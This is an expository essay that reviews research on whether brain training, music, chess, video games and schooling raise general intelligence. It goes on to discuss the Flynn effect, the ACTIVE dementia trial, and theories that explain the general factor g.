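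*Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (Rode, Robson and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of memory training in schools. 156 third-graders did an average of 17 half-hour sessions on a computer, while 126 others had ordinary lessons. Children who were good at the training game also tended to do well on other memory tasks and at schoolwork, so the game seemed to draw on abilities that mattered. But the trained children's gains on those other measures were very small and inconsistent. Thompson and colleagues also found correlation without transfer in adults.

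The largest experiment was Adrian Owen and colleagues' 2010 online study. *Evaluating Weaknesses of “Perceptual-Cognitive Training” and “Brain Training” Methods in Sport* reports that 11,430 people trained for six weeks on reasoning, memory, planning, attention and visuospatial tasks. They got better at the tasks they practised but not at any others, even those that looked closely related. With so many participants, sampling error is unlikely to explain the lack of wider improvement.

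Too little practice is a more plausible explanation. *Online games training aging brains* objects that many participants in Owen's study did not keep to the programme. In the experiment it describes, training games modestly improved reasoning, but not performance on two measures of working-memory span, two of switching between tasks and two of divided attention. One improvement among so many measures could easily be due to chance.

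In *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training* (2015), Hardy, Nelson and colleagues complain more broadly that many studies had few participants, trained only one or a few skills and stopped too early. They reported that a broader programme improved cognitive abilities in a large online trial with an active control group. Most of the team worked for Lumos Labs, which sells the Lumosity brain-training games. Gobet and Sala nevertheless find no compelling evidence that Lumosity or similar products improve real-life skills or performance on tests unlike the games.

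Longer training with commercial programs does not seem to have helped much either. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 healthy older adults spent three months on either a brain-training app or another activity. The app's users improved at every task they practised, but they improved no more than the control group on other tasks. Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, looked at 60,222 people, some of whom had been using brain-training programs on their own. The people who had used the programs scored no better than the others at working memory, reasoning or verbal tasks. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people worried about their memory may be more likely to take up training, which would hide a benefit.

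### Pooling the results

Most training experiments are too small to settle much on their own. In the studies that Sala and colleagues collected, the median group had about 20 people. With groups of that size, the true effect would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 0.3 as reliably would take about 175 people per group, and almost none of the studies had that many. A small experiment can easily miss a real gain, and when it does find a statistically significant one, the estimate is probably too large.

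Small samples also create patterns that look meaningful. Gobet and Sala retell an example from a textbook by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who present 30 simulated studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. A computer drew all 30 results at random around one true correlation of 0.33, but they run from −0.10 to 0.56. The link is significant in most of the studies in large organisations but in only half of those in small ones, so a reader who didn't know the data were simulated would naturally wonder what is different about small organisations.

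The usual remedy is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Sala and colleagues averaged 14 meta-analyses, which together covered 332 samples and 21,968 people. Four measured near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tasks. The other ten measured far transfer, to outcomes such as reasoning, processing speed, language and school subjects. Of those ten, four covered working-memory training in different groups of people, and the rest covered chess, music, video games and "exergames", which combine mental games with physical exercise.

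Their average effect sizes were:

| Studies included | Memory training: near transfer | Memory training: far transfer | All programmes: far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Only near transfer remains when studies use an active control group and the estimates are corrected. Using an active control group alone removes at least two-thirds of the far-transfer effect.

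Publication bias is the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results more readily than null ones. One way to correct for it is to fit a line through the studies:

$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the effect size in study i, and $SE_i$ is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. If small studies tend to be published only when their results are favourable, effect sizes will rise with the standard error. The intercept $b_0$ then estimates the effect size at a standard error of zero.

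This method can give strange answers. For action video games compared with an active control activity, it gave −0.43, which would mean the games did serious harm. Sala and colleagues instead used an estimate of −0.01 from another method. When the line showed no sign of a positive effect, they chose whichever available estimate was closest to zero. For working-memory training in typically developing children, this meant keeping the original 0.01 when the line gave 0.12. The rule avoids absurd results, but it makes the last row of the table look more consistent than the data are. The uncorrected 0.04 in the row above does not depend on this rule, so it is the better number to remember.

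Sala and colleagues could also test the objection that different programmes should not be averaged together. In 2019, 48 training researchers argued that every programme differs from the others and will have its own pattern of effects. If so, the ten far-transfer averages should differ by more than chance would produce. With active control groups, they ranged from −0.03 to 0.10 and had a variance of 0.0021, which is less than the 0.0030 or so that chance alone would produce. The data therefore give no sign that some programmes work and others do not.

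The same test does find real differences in near transfer, where the variance was 0.0131, more than three times what chance would produce, and children gained much more than adults. These results partly answer Barnett and Ceci, because they suggest that a single average for far transfer is reasonable across these programmes and age groups. But the studies vary little on some of the nine dimensions. For example, Sala and colleagues included only tests taken immediately after training.

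Whether benefits take time to appear is easier to examine in studies of Cogmed, a commercial working-memory programme that usually takes 25 sessions over five weeks. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies and sorted the tests by how closely they resembled the training. The effect was 0.57 on memory tasks much like the practised ones, 0.25 on other memory tasks, and 0.05 on everything else. In studies that tested people again later, the effect on these other tests was still 0.05, so there is no sign of a delayed benefit. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory predicts this steady decline as the tests become less like the training, and here the researchers judged the overlap from the tasks themselves.

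Gobet and Sala describe two later experiments that suggest what the shared elements might be. In one, people who learned a visualisation strategy did better at n-back. In the other, the strategy also helped with new versions of n-back, but not with working-memory tasks that had a different structure. People seem to learn a good way of doing one kind of task, which stops helping when the structure of the task changes.

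Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group affects the results. Jacky Au and colleagues (2020) compared studies with active and passive control groups and found no meaningful difference between them. Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues counted some studies more than once, mixed near with far transfer, and accepted undemanding activities as active controls. They point to a laboratory in Padua that has reported unusually large benefits from memory training in older adults. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which does not feel much like training. When other researchers used the same programme and gave the control group a demanding visual search task, they found no far transfer. Even if Au and colleagues are right, the far-transfer effect would rise only to 0.12, as shown in the table's first row.

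Random error in an outcome test could also hide a gain by making effect sizes look smaller, but it shrinks them in proportion. If a test has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between people, an observed effect of 0.04 corresponds to a true effect of about 0.05. Gobet and Sala still recommend giving several tests of each ability, since a gain on one reasoning test might reflect a trick that works only on that test.

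### Chess, video games and music

Chess lessons are a popular way of trying to make children better at mathematics. Across nine studies, Sala and colleagues found an average far-transfer effect of 0.13. Only three of the nine had an active control group, and their average was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.15 to 0.25. That range includes both no benefit and a worthwhile one. The chess studies are weak evidence against far transfer because so few of them were well controlled.

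The evidence on video games is better. For action games, 25 comparisons with active control groups gave an average effect of 0.10, but the results were lopsided in a way that suggests negative findings are missing. Correcting for publication bias brought the average down to zero. Much of the early enthusiasm came from the laboratories of Shawn Green and Daphne Bavelier, who reported far larger benefits than anyone else. According to Gobet and Sala, this is probably because some results went unreported and Green and Bavelier presented others as coming from separate groups of people when they did not. Green and Bavelier have since published corrections. For other video games, the average effect fell from 0.15 to 0.03 when Sala and colleagues counted only comparisons with active control groups.

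Music lessons are the strongest candidate for an exception, but Sala and Gobet concluded in a 2020 meta-analysis that the lessons do not improve thinking in general. They pooled 54 studies of nearly 7,000 children and found an average effect size of 0.18 on tests unrelated to music. In studies with active control groups, the effect was 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero. It was also 0.06 in studies that randomly assigned children to music lessons but had no active control group.

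Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They objected mainly that in some studies the control children practised picking out the sounds in words, and the researchers then tested both groups on that skill. These studies compared far transfer from music with near transfer from language training, so a result of zero would mean that music lessons had improved the skill as much as language training had. Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, along with studies that had not tested the children beforehand and a few extreme results. The average effect was then 0.23, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.33.

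Bigand and Tillmann also challenged the finding about random assignment. Sala and Gobet had removed five results for having too much influence on the average, but when Bigand and Tillmann ran the same program, it flagged nine. With all nine removed, studies with random assignment no longer differed significantly from the rest. The reanalysis is convincing on this point, because a conclusion that depends on four results out of more than a hundred is fragile.

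It is less convincing as proof that music lessons cause the benefit. The 0.23 includes many studies in which the control group did no special activity, so attention and expectation could account for part of it. Bigand and Tillmann found no significant difference between active and passive control groups, but such a test can easily miss a real difference. They also suggest that music may rival direct language training, because the 21 comparisons they removed showed no significant difference. The average of those comparisons was −0.13, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.10, which is also compatible with language training being clearly better. They ask for new experiments with random assignment and fairer control groups.

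One standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points, so an effect of 0.23 would equal about 3.5 points. Bigand and Tillmann compare it with the effect of homework on school achievement, which was 0.29 in one large review. An effect of 0.23 would make music lessons worthwhile for a school, especially as many children enjoy them. It would also show that far transfer sometimes occurs, contrary to Sala and colleagues' claim that its absence is an "invariant of human cognition".

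### What an average near zero leaves open

Sala and colleagues pooled all the far-transfer studies with active control groups and found an average effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). The top of that range corresponds to about one IQ point. For working-memory training alone, the average was also 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07).

These intervals rule out the idea that made working-memory training so attractive, that practising n-back builds the ability behind both the game and the reasoning test. Thompson and colleagues' players improved by more than two standard deviations at n-back. Scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.50, so if the idea were right, the players should also have improved by about one standard deviation at reasoning, or 15 IQ points. The data are hard to reconcile with an average gain of even two points from this sort of training.

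An average is less informative about any particular programme. Sala and colleagues estimated the variance in true effects between studies at 0.003, although this was not significantly different from zero. If that estimate is right, most programmes have a true effect between about −0.08 and 0.14, and the best of them might produce a gain of two IQ points.

Training could also benefit some people but not most. Gobet and Sala reject this, arguing that if the average effect is zero and some people gain, training must make others worse, which they consider absurd. Their argument works if the average is exactly zero. But if one person in ten gained 0.7 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.07, which is still inside the interval.

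So far, however, nobody has good evidence that such a group exists. Jaeggi and colleagues argued in 2011 that the people who improve most at n-back also improve most at reasoning. Gobet and Sala point out that this can happen without any transfer, because somebody who is tired at the first session and alert at the last will seem to improve at both. Other researchers have noted that people with low initial scores gain the most, but some of them had a bad day and would have scored higher on the second test without training. To find a group that really benefits, researchers would have to compare its members with similar people in a control group.

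The averages also apply only to the amounts of training that people have tried, usually weeks or months. In the music studies, longer courses did not produce clearly larger benefits. But research links schooling, which lasts for years, to modestly higher scores on tests of general ability.

Finally, nearly all of these experiments measure how well people do on a test, not how quickly they learn something new. Thorndike and Woodworth wrote in 1901 that practice at one task might leave a person no better at another but able to improve at it faster, and that their experiments did not test for this. Gobet and Sala count "learning to learn" among the theories that the evidence has refuted, because it predicts far transfer. But a short reasoning test gives people little time to learn anything. A better experiment would teach the trained group and the control group the same unfamiliar skill, and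 record how much practice each group needs to master it.

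## Does schooling or any other broad experience raise general ability?

People with more years of schooling score higher on intelligence tests. That alone proves little, because children who score well also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 28 studies that tried to separate the two explanations, with 615,812 participants in all. They expressed the results as IQ points gained per extra year of schooling:

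| What the studies compared | Participants | Gain per year | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| People before and after a law made compulsory schooling longer | 456,963 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| People with similar early test scores who went on to different amounts of education | 51,645 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

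Studies based on school-entry cut-off dates give the largest estimate of schooling's effect. Two children born a few weeks apart can be a school year apart, so if scores jump at the cut-off, the extra year of school is the likely cause. In an Israeli study of more than 12,000 children, a year of schooling raised scores on all twelve tests, by about twice as much as a year of age did. But many of the tests in these studies covered reading, arithmetic and other subjects that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

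Changes in schooling laws provide evidence of longer-term effects. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, starting at different times in different places. Young men who had to stay in school longer scored an estimated 3.7 points higher on the army's intelligence test at about 19 for each extra year of schooling. Such laws affect only people who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could, so the result may not apply to pupils who would have stayed anyway.

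The studies that compare people with similar early scores are the weakest. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* explains why for higher education. Any test is a noisy measure of ability. Among children with the same score at 11, those who later go to university are probably slightly more able than their scores suggest, and they would score higher at 40 than the others even if university taught them nothing. Allowing for this noise shrinks the estimated benefit.

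About two IQ points a year is therefore the best guide to the lasting effect of ordinary schooling. The effect showed no sign of fading in the studies of legal changes, where the estimate was 1.7 points for people tested at 18 and 2.4 for people tested at 71. Two points is 0.13 standard deviations, several times the average far-transfer effect of brain training. We can't multiply it by twelve to get the effect of a whole school career, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years add up. But it is enough to show that schooling can raise scores on intelligence tests.

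### Does g rise, or only particular skills?

Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced the idea of g, thought that education has a large effect on specific abilities and little or none on g. A simple equation shows how to test this:

$$x_j = \lambda_j g + \delta_j S + e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a person's score on test j, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how closely that test is tied to g. S is years of schooling, $\delta_j$ is any direct effect of schooling on that one test, and $e_j$ is everything else. If schooling works only by raising g, every $\delta_j$ is zero and each score rises in proportion to the test's loading, so a test with a loading of 0.8 gains twice as much as one with 0.4. If schooling teaches only separate skills, g does not change and the gains can follow any pattern.

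Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, applied this to 1,091 people born in 1936, most of them living around Edinburgh. Nearly all had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, in which schooling acted through g alone, through g and some direct effects, or through direct effects alone. The last fitted best, with the three models scoring 53,515, 53,506 and 53,496 on a standard index that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better.

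This is good evidence against an effect through g alone, but weaker evidence against a mixture. When Ritchie and colleagues adjusted each of the ten tests separately for IQ at 11, the best model's lead over the mixture shrank from 10 points to 2. They also had only one childhood test, so they could not directly measure how much each person's g had changed. Any general benefit may have worn off in the half-century after these people left school.

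Even in the model where schooling had no effect on g, it was directly linked to scores on seven of the ten tests. One of the seven was a matrix reasoning test, the kind that n-back practice failed to improve. The other three tested memory for sequences of digits, letters or locations. So school seems to have improved a broad range of these people's skills, whether or not it raised g.

Newer studies also find wide gains. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory, fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence, which is the use of acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. Petrova (2025), in *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation*, describes a later analysis which found that school also improves the skills people use to control their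 behaviour and pursue goals. A rise in g would produce gains this wide, but so would teaching many separate skills. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need many tests per person and a model like the one above, but most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled analysed each test separately.

Lessons could improve scores on reasoning tests without changing anything very deep. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils may pick up better strategies and test-taking skills. It also raises the possibility that years of mental stimulation change the brain. Judd and Kievit, in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, looked for such a change in thousands of people and found none in brain volume, surface area or the thickness of the cortex. This counts slightly against the second idea, although such measures are too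 coarse to detect most of what a person learns.

### Rising scores across generations

Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade for most of the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Published averages don't show it because test publishers rescale each new edition so that the average is 100 again. Researchers can see it when a new generation takes an old edition and averages above 100, or when the same people take both editions and score lower on the new one.

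*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide gain between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 IQ points overall, with 35 for fluid intelligence and 25 for crystallised. By 2013 standards, an average person from 1909 would score about 70, roughly the score at which clinicians begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Half the population of 1909 is unlikely to have been that incapable, so at least part of the rise must be something other than general ability.

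Differences between subtests also suggest that the rise in IQ scores did not come entirely from g. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive editions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. Overall IQ rose by 3.05 points per decade across birth cohorts, but scores on Coding, a timed task, rose by 5.2 points per decade, while Vocabulary showed no significant change. If the rise had come entirely from g, each subtest would have improved in proportion to its g loading, and eight of the eleven did not. Several picture and puzzle subtests rose by more than their loadings predicted, and several verbal ones by less.

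Giangrande and colleagues describe these departures as small to moderate, but some were large compared with the trend itself. Vocabulary, for example, fell short of its predicted rise by about 3.3 points per decade. Their model with a single general factor also fitted the data rather poorly, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating how much of the rise was in g.

Some researchers call the gains "hollow" for this reason. Giangrande and colleagues reply that g is a statistical construct and shouldn't be equated with intelligence. They also point out that nobody dismisses the harm from iodine deficiency or fetal alcohol syndrome just because it doesn't track g. This is a fair defence of why the gains matter, but it leaves open whether people became more able in general. Their explanation is that better conditions raised ability overall while modern life rewarded people for specialising,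 so some skills grew faster than others.

Genetic change is far too slow to explain the Flynn effect, so the environment must have played a large part, and longer schooling is one possible cause. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* lists several countries where IQ scores have recently stagnated or fallen, including Denmark, Finland and the United States.

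### Early-childhood programmes

Programmes for young children often produce quick gains that fade. *Timing Matters* cites a large meta-analysis in which about 45% of the initial gain in cognitive skills persisted after 6 to 12 months, and 18% after one to two years.

Children in the programme usually remember what they learned, but the others catch up, which some researchers regard as good news. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) think the term "catch-up" is misleading. In a randomised trial, the control group shows how the children in the programme would have done without it. If the control group can soon count and name letters just as well, the programme taught those skills earlier but did not leave the children ahead.

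Fade-out fits poorly with the popular theory that "skills beget skills", which holds that children with stronger early skills get more out of every later lesson, so an early lead should last or even grow. A programme that raised children's general ability to learn should also produce a lasting or growing lead, so fade-out suggests that most programmes do not raise that ability.

Some programmes have nevertheless improved adult outcomes. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, pooled randomised trials of 29 programmes, ranging from nurse home visits to reading lessons. The effects on children's skills faded considerably within two years, but the average effect on adult outcomes was still about 0.04 standard deviations. In Boston, children who won a preschool place at random went further in education than those who did not, although their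 primary-school test scores were no higher. Higher general ability is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit. Hart and colleagues think researchers may lack good measures of whatever did cause it.

It is unclear why ordinary schooling has more durable effects on test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that extra education leads people into more complex jobs, where they keep using their skills.

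### The ACTIVE trial

The American trial ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) recruited 2,802 people aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999. It randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a control group that received nothing. The memory group learned mnemonic strategies, and the reasoning group learned to solve problems that follow a serial pattern. The speed group searched for objects on a computer screen and had less time to look as they improved. Training consisted of up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. Some of those who completed at least eight sessions were then randomly chosen for up to four booster sessions after 11 months and up to four more after 35 months.

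People mostly got better at what they had practised. Right after training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved at speed, 74% of the reasoning group at reasoning, and 26% of the memory group at memory. The speed and reasoning gains were still detectable ten years later, but *Educating the Brain to Avoid Dementia* cites ACTIVE as an example of training whose benefits do not extend beyond the trained skill. *Alzheimer’s disease prevention* notes, however, that after ten years all three groups reported less difficulty with everyday activities than the control group did. These were self-reports, and the control group had received no attention from trainers, so expectation may explain some of the difference.

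Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, linked 2,021 of the trial's participants to their records in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The table gives the share of each group diagnosed with dementia by the end of 2019. The hazard ratio is the group's rate of diagnosis divided by the control group's, so 0.75 means a rate one-quarter lower.

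| Group | Diagnosed | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 48.7% | |
| Memory | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed, everyone | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed without boosters | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

The result that made headlines came from the group that had speed training with boosters. None of the three kinds of training had a statistically significant effect overall, and the registered analysis plan did not mention boosters. Coe and colleagues call the omission an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial's design from the start.

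The comparison with the control group is also slightly unfair, because only people who completed most of the training could receive boosters, while the control group includes people who would have dropped out. Dropping out may be a bad sign, since 52% of the people who dropped out later received a dementia diagnosis. A fairer comparison, between speed-trained people who were and were not chosen for boosters, gave a borderline hazard ratio of 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00. One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed-training software. The finding deserves another trial, but it is not yet a reason to expect about 20 hours of training to prevent dementia.

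Even if the protection is real, it is different from higher general ability. A drug that lowers blood pressure may prevent a stroke and so preserve a person's memory for decades, but nobody would expect it to make a healthy person better at algebra. Higher ability might also delay a diagnosis, because a person's abilities would have to decline further before anyone noticed a problem. But if speed training had worked by raising general ability, the people who received it should also have improved on the memory and reasoning tests.

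### Hours and variety

Participants in Thompson and colleagues' experiment trained on n-back for about 13 hours. A school year has about 900 hours of lessons. If schooling adds two IQ points in that time at a steady rate, 13 hours of school would add about 0.03 points, which no experiment could detect. So the failure of short training courses does not show that an hour of n-back raises general ability less than an hour of school does.

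However, more hours on the same task would probably not raise general ability. The two students who learned to recall more than 80 digits had practised for several hundred hours, and Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements would predict little benefit on other tasks no matter how long they continued.

Schooling gives pupils practice at reading, arithmetic, maps, essays, following instructions and sitting still with a difficult problem, and most mental tests share some of those elements. It could therefore raise scores on many tests through a large number of near transfers, without any far transfer or change in g. This would explain why the gains are wide but uneven. It remains a conjecture because schooling differs from brain training in both hours and variety. A proper test would compare hundreds of hours on one task with the same number spread over many. The evidence so far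 supports only the claim that years of varied learning make people better at a wide range of mental tasks, and nobody has found a single exercise that does the same.

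## Why do people's mental abilities correlate if training one does not improve the others?

In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that children who got good marks in one school subject tended to get good marks in the others. Hundreds of studies have since found the same pattern, known as the positive manifold, in mental tests. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

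Spearman thought a single general factor lay behind it. His model is the previous section's equation without the terms for schooling:

$$x_j = \lambda_j g + e_j$$

As before, $x_j$ is the score on test j and $\lambda_j$ the test's loading on g, while $e_j$ is everything that affects this test alone, including luck. Scores and g are both measured in standard deviations from the average. Because the specific parts of different tests have nothing to do with one another, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

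$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

Factor analysis reverses this calculation, estimating the loadings from the correlations. Suppose three tests correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce all three figures, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, here 64%, 49% and 36%. A good fit to three tests is weak evidence for the model, because some set of loadings will nearly always fit. With ten tests, ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations, so the model can fail to fit the data.

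Principal components analysis is a similar method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. A commenter on dynomight's *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021) explains that factor analysis, unlike principal components analysis, assumes a hidden variable behind the scores. The two methods usually give similar results. If ten tests each load 0.7 on g, then g accounts for 49% of the variance in scores and the first principal component for 54%, because the weighted sum also includes a little of the variance specific to each test. Researchers often call both the factor and the first component g.

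Spearman's model failed when psychologists tried it on larger sets of tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more closely than their loadings on g would imply. Louis Thurstone rejected g and proposed seven separate abilities instead, as *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* recounts. But people who were strong in one ability tended to be strong in the others, and Thurstone later accepted a general factor above the seven. John Carroll's widely used hierarchy has narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid and crystallised intelligence in the middle, and g at the top.

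g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in large and varied sets of tests. It also correlates almost perfectly with fluid intelligence, which tests like Raven's matrices measure. So when n-back practice failed to improve scores on those matrices, it failed to improve something very close to g.

### Does a common factor prove a common cause?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, argues that the general factor is just another way of describing the positive correlations. If all the tests correlate positively with one another, one factor must mathematically correlate positively with all of them. The same applies to measurements of cars. When Shalizi has his students analyse ten measurements of different car models, the leading factor is roughly size, since bigger cars tend to have bigger engines, more seats and wider turning circles. Size is a useful summary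 of this pattern, but nobody would assume that a single part of the car causes it.

The mathematics does not guarantee that the factor will be large, so Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, about as much as g does in real scores. The comparison slightly favors his argument, because real test batteries usually have more than five tests, and the average fell to 43% with six. It fell to 29% when he kept the correlations among five tests below 0.5. Even so, a factor that accounts for a large share of the variance is weak evidence of a single cause.

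Shalizi also suspects that psychologists have made the positive correlations inevitable by accepting new intelligence tests only if they correlate with the old ones. Kovacs and Conway reject this because tests of working memory correlate with one another, though nobody required them to. The pattern also occurs in physical fitness, where nobody selected the tests to produce it. dynomight found no negative correlations between tests such as grip strength and pull-ups among 619 college students in Michigan.

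Defenders of g often point to what it predicts. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life. These predictions are good evidence that g is meaningful, but they do not show that it is a single cause. Shalizi accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that IQ predicts such things. He guesses that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict success in life even better. If it did, that would not show that one hidden quantity makes people clever, fit and good-looking.

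Socioeconomic status is a real example of such a score. It combines things like income and education, and is a result of them rather than their cause. Kovacs and Conway (2019) see IQ the same way, as an index of separate abilities. In their view, g only seems to explain why people do well on many tests, because it is a summary of the fact that they do.

Shalizi compares factor analysis to a watch that has stopped at twelve. It may be twelve o'clock, but the watch is no evidence of it. Similarly, a single cause may underlie most mental performance, but finding out requires evidence other than the correlations.

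### One cause

Spearman imagined g as a kind of mental energy. Later proposals identify it with the speed of mental operations, the efficiency of nerve cells or the capacity of working memory. In each account, one property of the brain affects every task, as the voltage in a house affects every lamp.

Nobody has found a single property of the brain that explains g, the general factor in mental test scores. The condition of the white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, is a promising candidate but explains only about 10% of the variation in g. Simple laboratory tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, hardly correlate with one another, yet each correlates modestly with g. Kovacs and Conway take this as a sign that g has several independent sources.

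Brain damage can destroy spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse, which could not happen if people used the same ability for both. This is a strong objection to general intelligence, or g, as an all-purpose reasoning faculty. It is a weaker objection to g as a property that different parts of the brain share, such as speed, because damage to one part does not show that the parts had no such property in common. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, held the second view. He insisted that g is not a mental process, because a process could be discovered by watching one person, while a factor appears only when we compare many people.

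A single quantity can also have many origins. The commenter on dynomight's post gives the example of temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, and the heat behaves the same way whatever its source. Thousands of genes and experiences might each slightly raise or lower all of a person's abilities, and g would be the sum of these effects. This version is more plausible than mental energy, but it requires the influences to affect abilities in roughly the same proportions. If some mainly helped with words and others with shapes, there would be several quantities instead of a single g.

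### Many small processes

Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a general factor can appear when there is nothing general behind it. In his theory, each test draws on many small, independent mental processes, and tests correlate because they share some of them. If one test adds up $n_1$ equally important processes, another adds up $n_2$, and they have k in common, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

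Two tests that each use 100 processes and share 49 of them will correlate at 0.49.

Shalizi simulated a version of this with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 independent abilities. Each test used between 232 and 882 abilities, and only three abilities contributed to all 11. Factor analysis nevertheless found a general factor that accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check found no evidence of more than one factor. Over a thousand repetitions, the general factor's average share of the variance was lower, at 29%. Shalizi admits that his simulated tests fit a single factor too well, because real intelligence tests fail the same check.

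Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections to Thomson's theory, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards ought to share most of their processes, but the two correlate only modestly. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they seem to use few processes. These objections are reasonable, but they rely on guesses about which processes a test uses, and nobody can count those processes. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* argues that the theory is hard to dismiss because it seems impossible to build a test that measures only one thing.

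Edward Thorndike proposed a similar theory in 1927. He had already used shared elements to explain transfer in his experiments with Woodworth, and he now used much the same idea to explain correlation. The training results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If two tests correlate because they share elements, practice at one would seem bound to improve performance on the other.

### Abilities that help each other grow

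Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. A child with a large vocabulary gets more out of reading, for example, and a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn new strategies, which in turn make better use of memory. They call this mutualism, a term from biology for species that benefit one another. Their equation comes from models of animal populations:

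$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability i, $a_i$ is how fast it grows, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach by itself. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability j helps ability i. Without help, an ability grows quickly and then levels off at its limit. With help, it levels off higher, at

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$$

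Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and drew the limit of each ability independently. When the abilities did not help each other, their final levels were uncorrelated. When they did, with every $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05, the correlations were about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. A person with a few unusually high limits then did better at everything, but those limits might be in memory for one person and in language for another. Giving the limits a correlation of 0.5, with no mutual help, produced almost the same pattern, so researchers could not tell from the final scores which process had generated them.

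To look for evidence of mutualism, Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence each helped the other to grow. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, simulated data with the same correlations and analysed them in five ways. Only the method that Ren and colleagues had used suggested that one ability boosted the other. Two analyses that reversed the time order suggested the opposite, a fourth found no effect, and a model without any direct influence between the abilities also fitted very well. The study by Ren and colleagues therefore cannot count as support for mutualism, although the simulations do not refute it.

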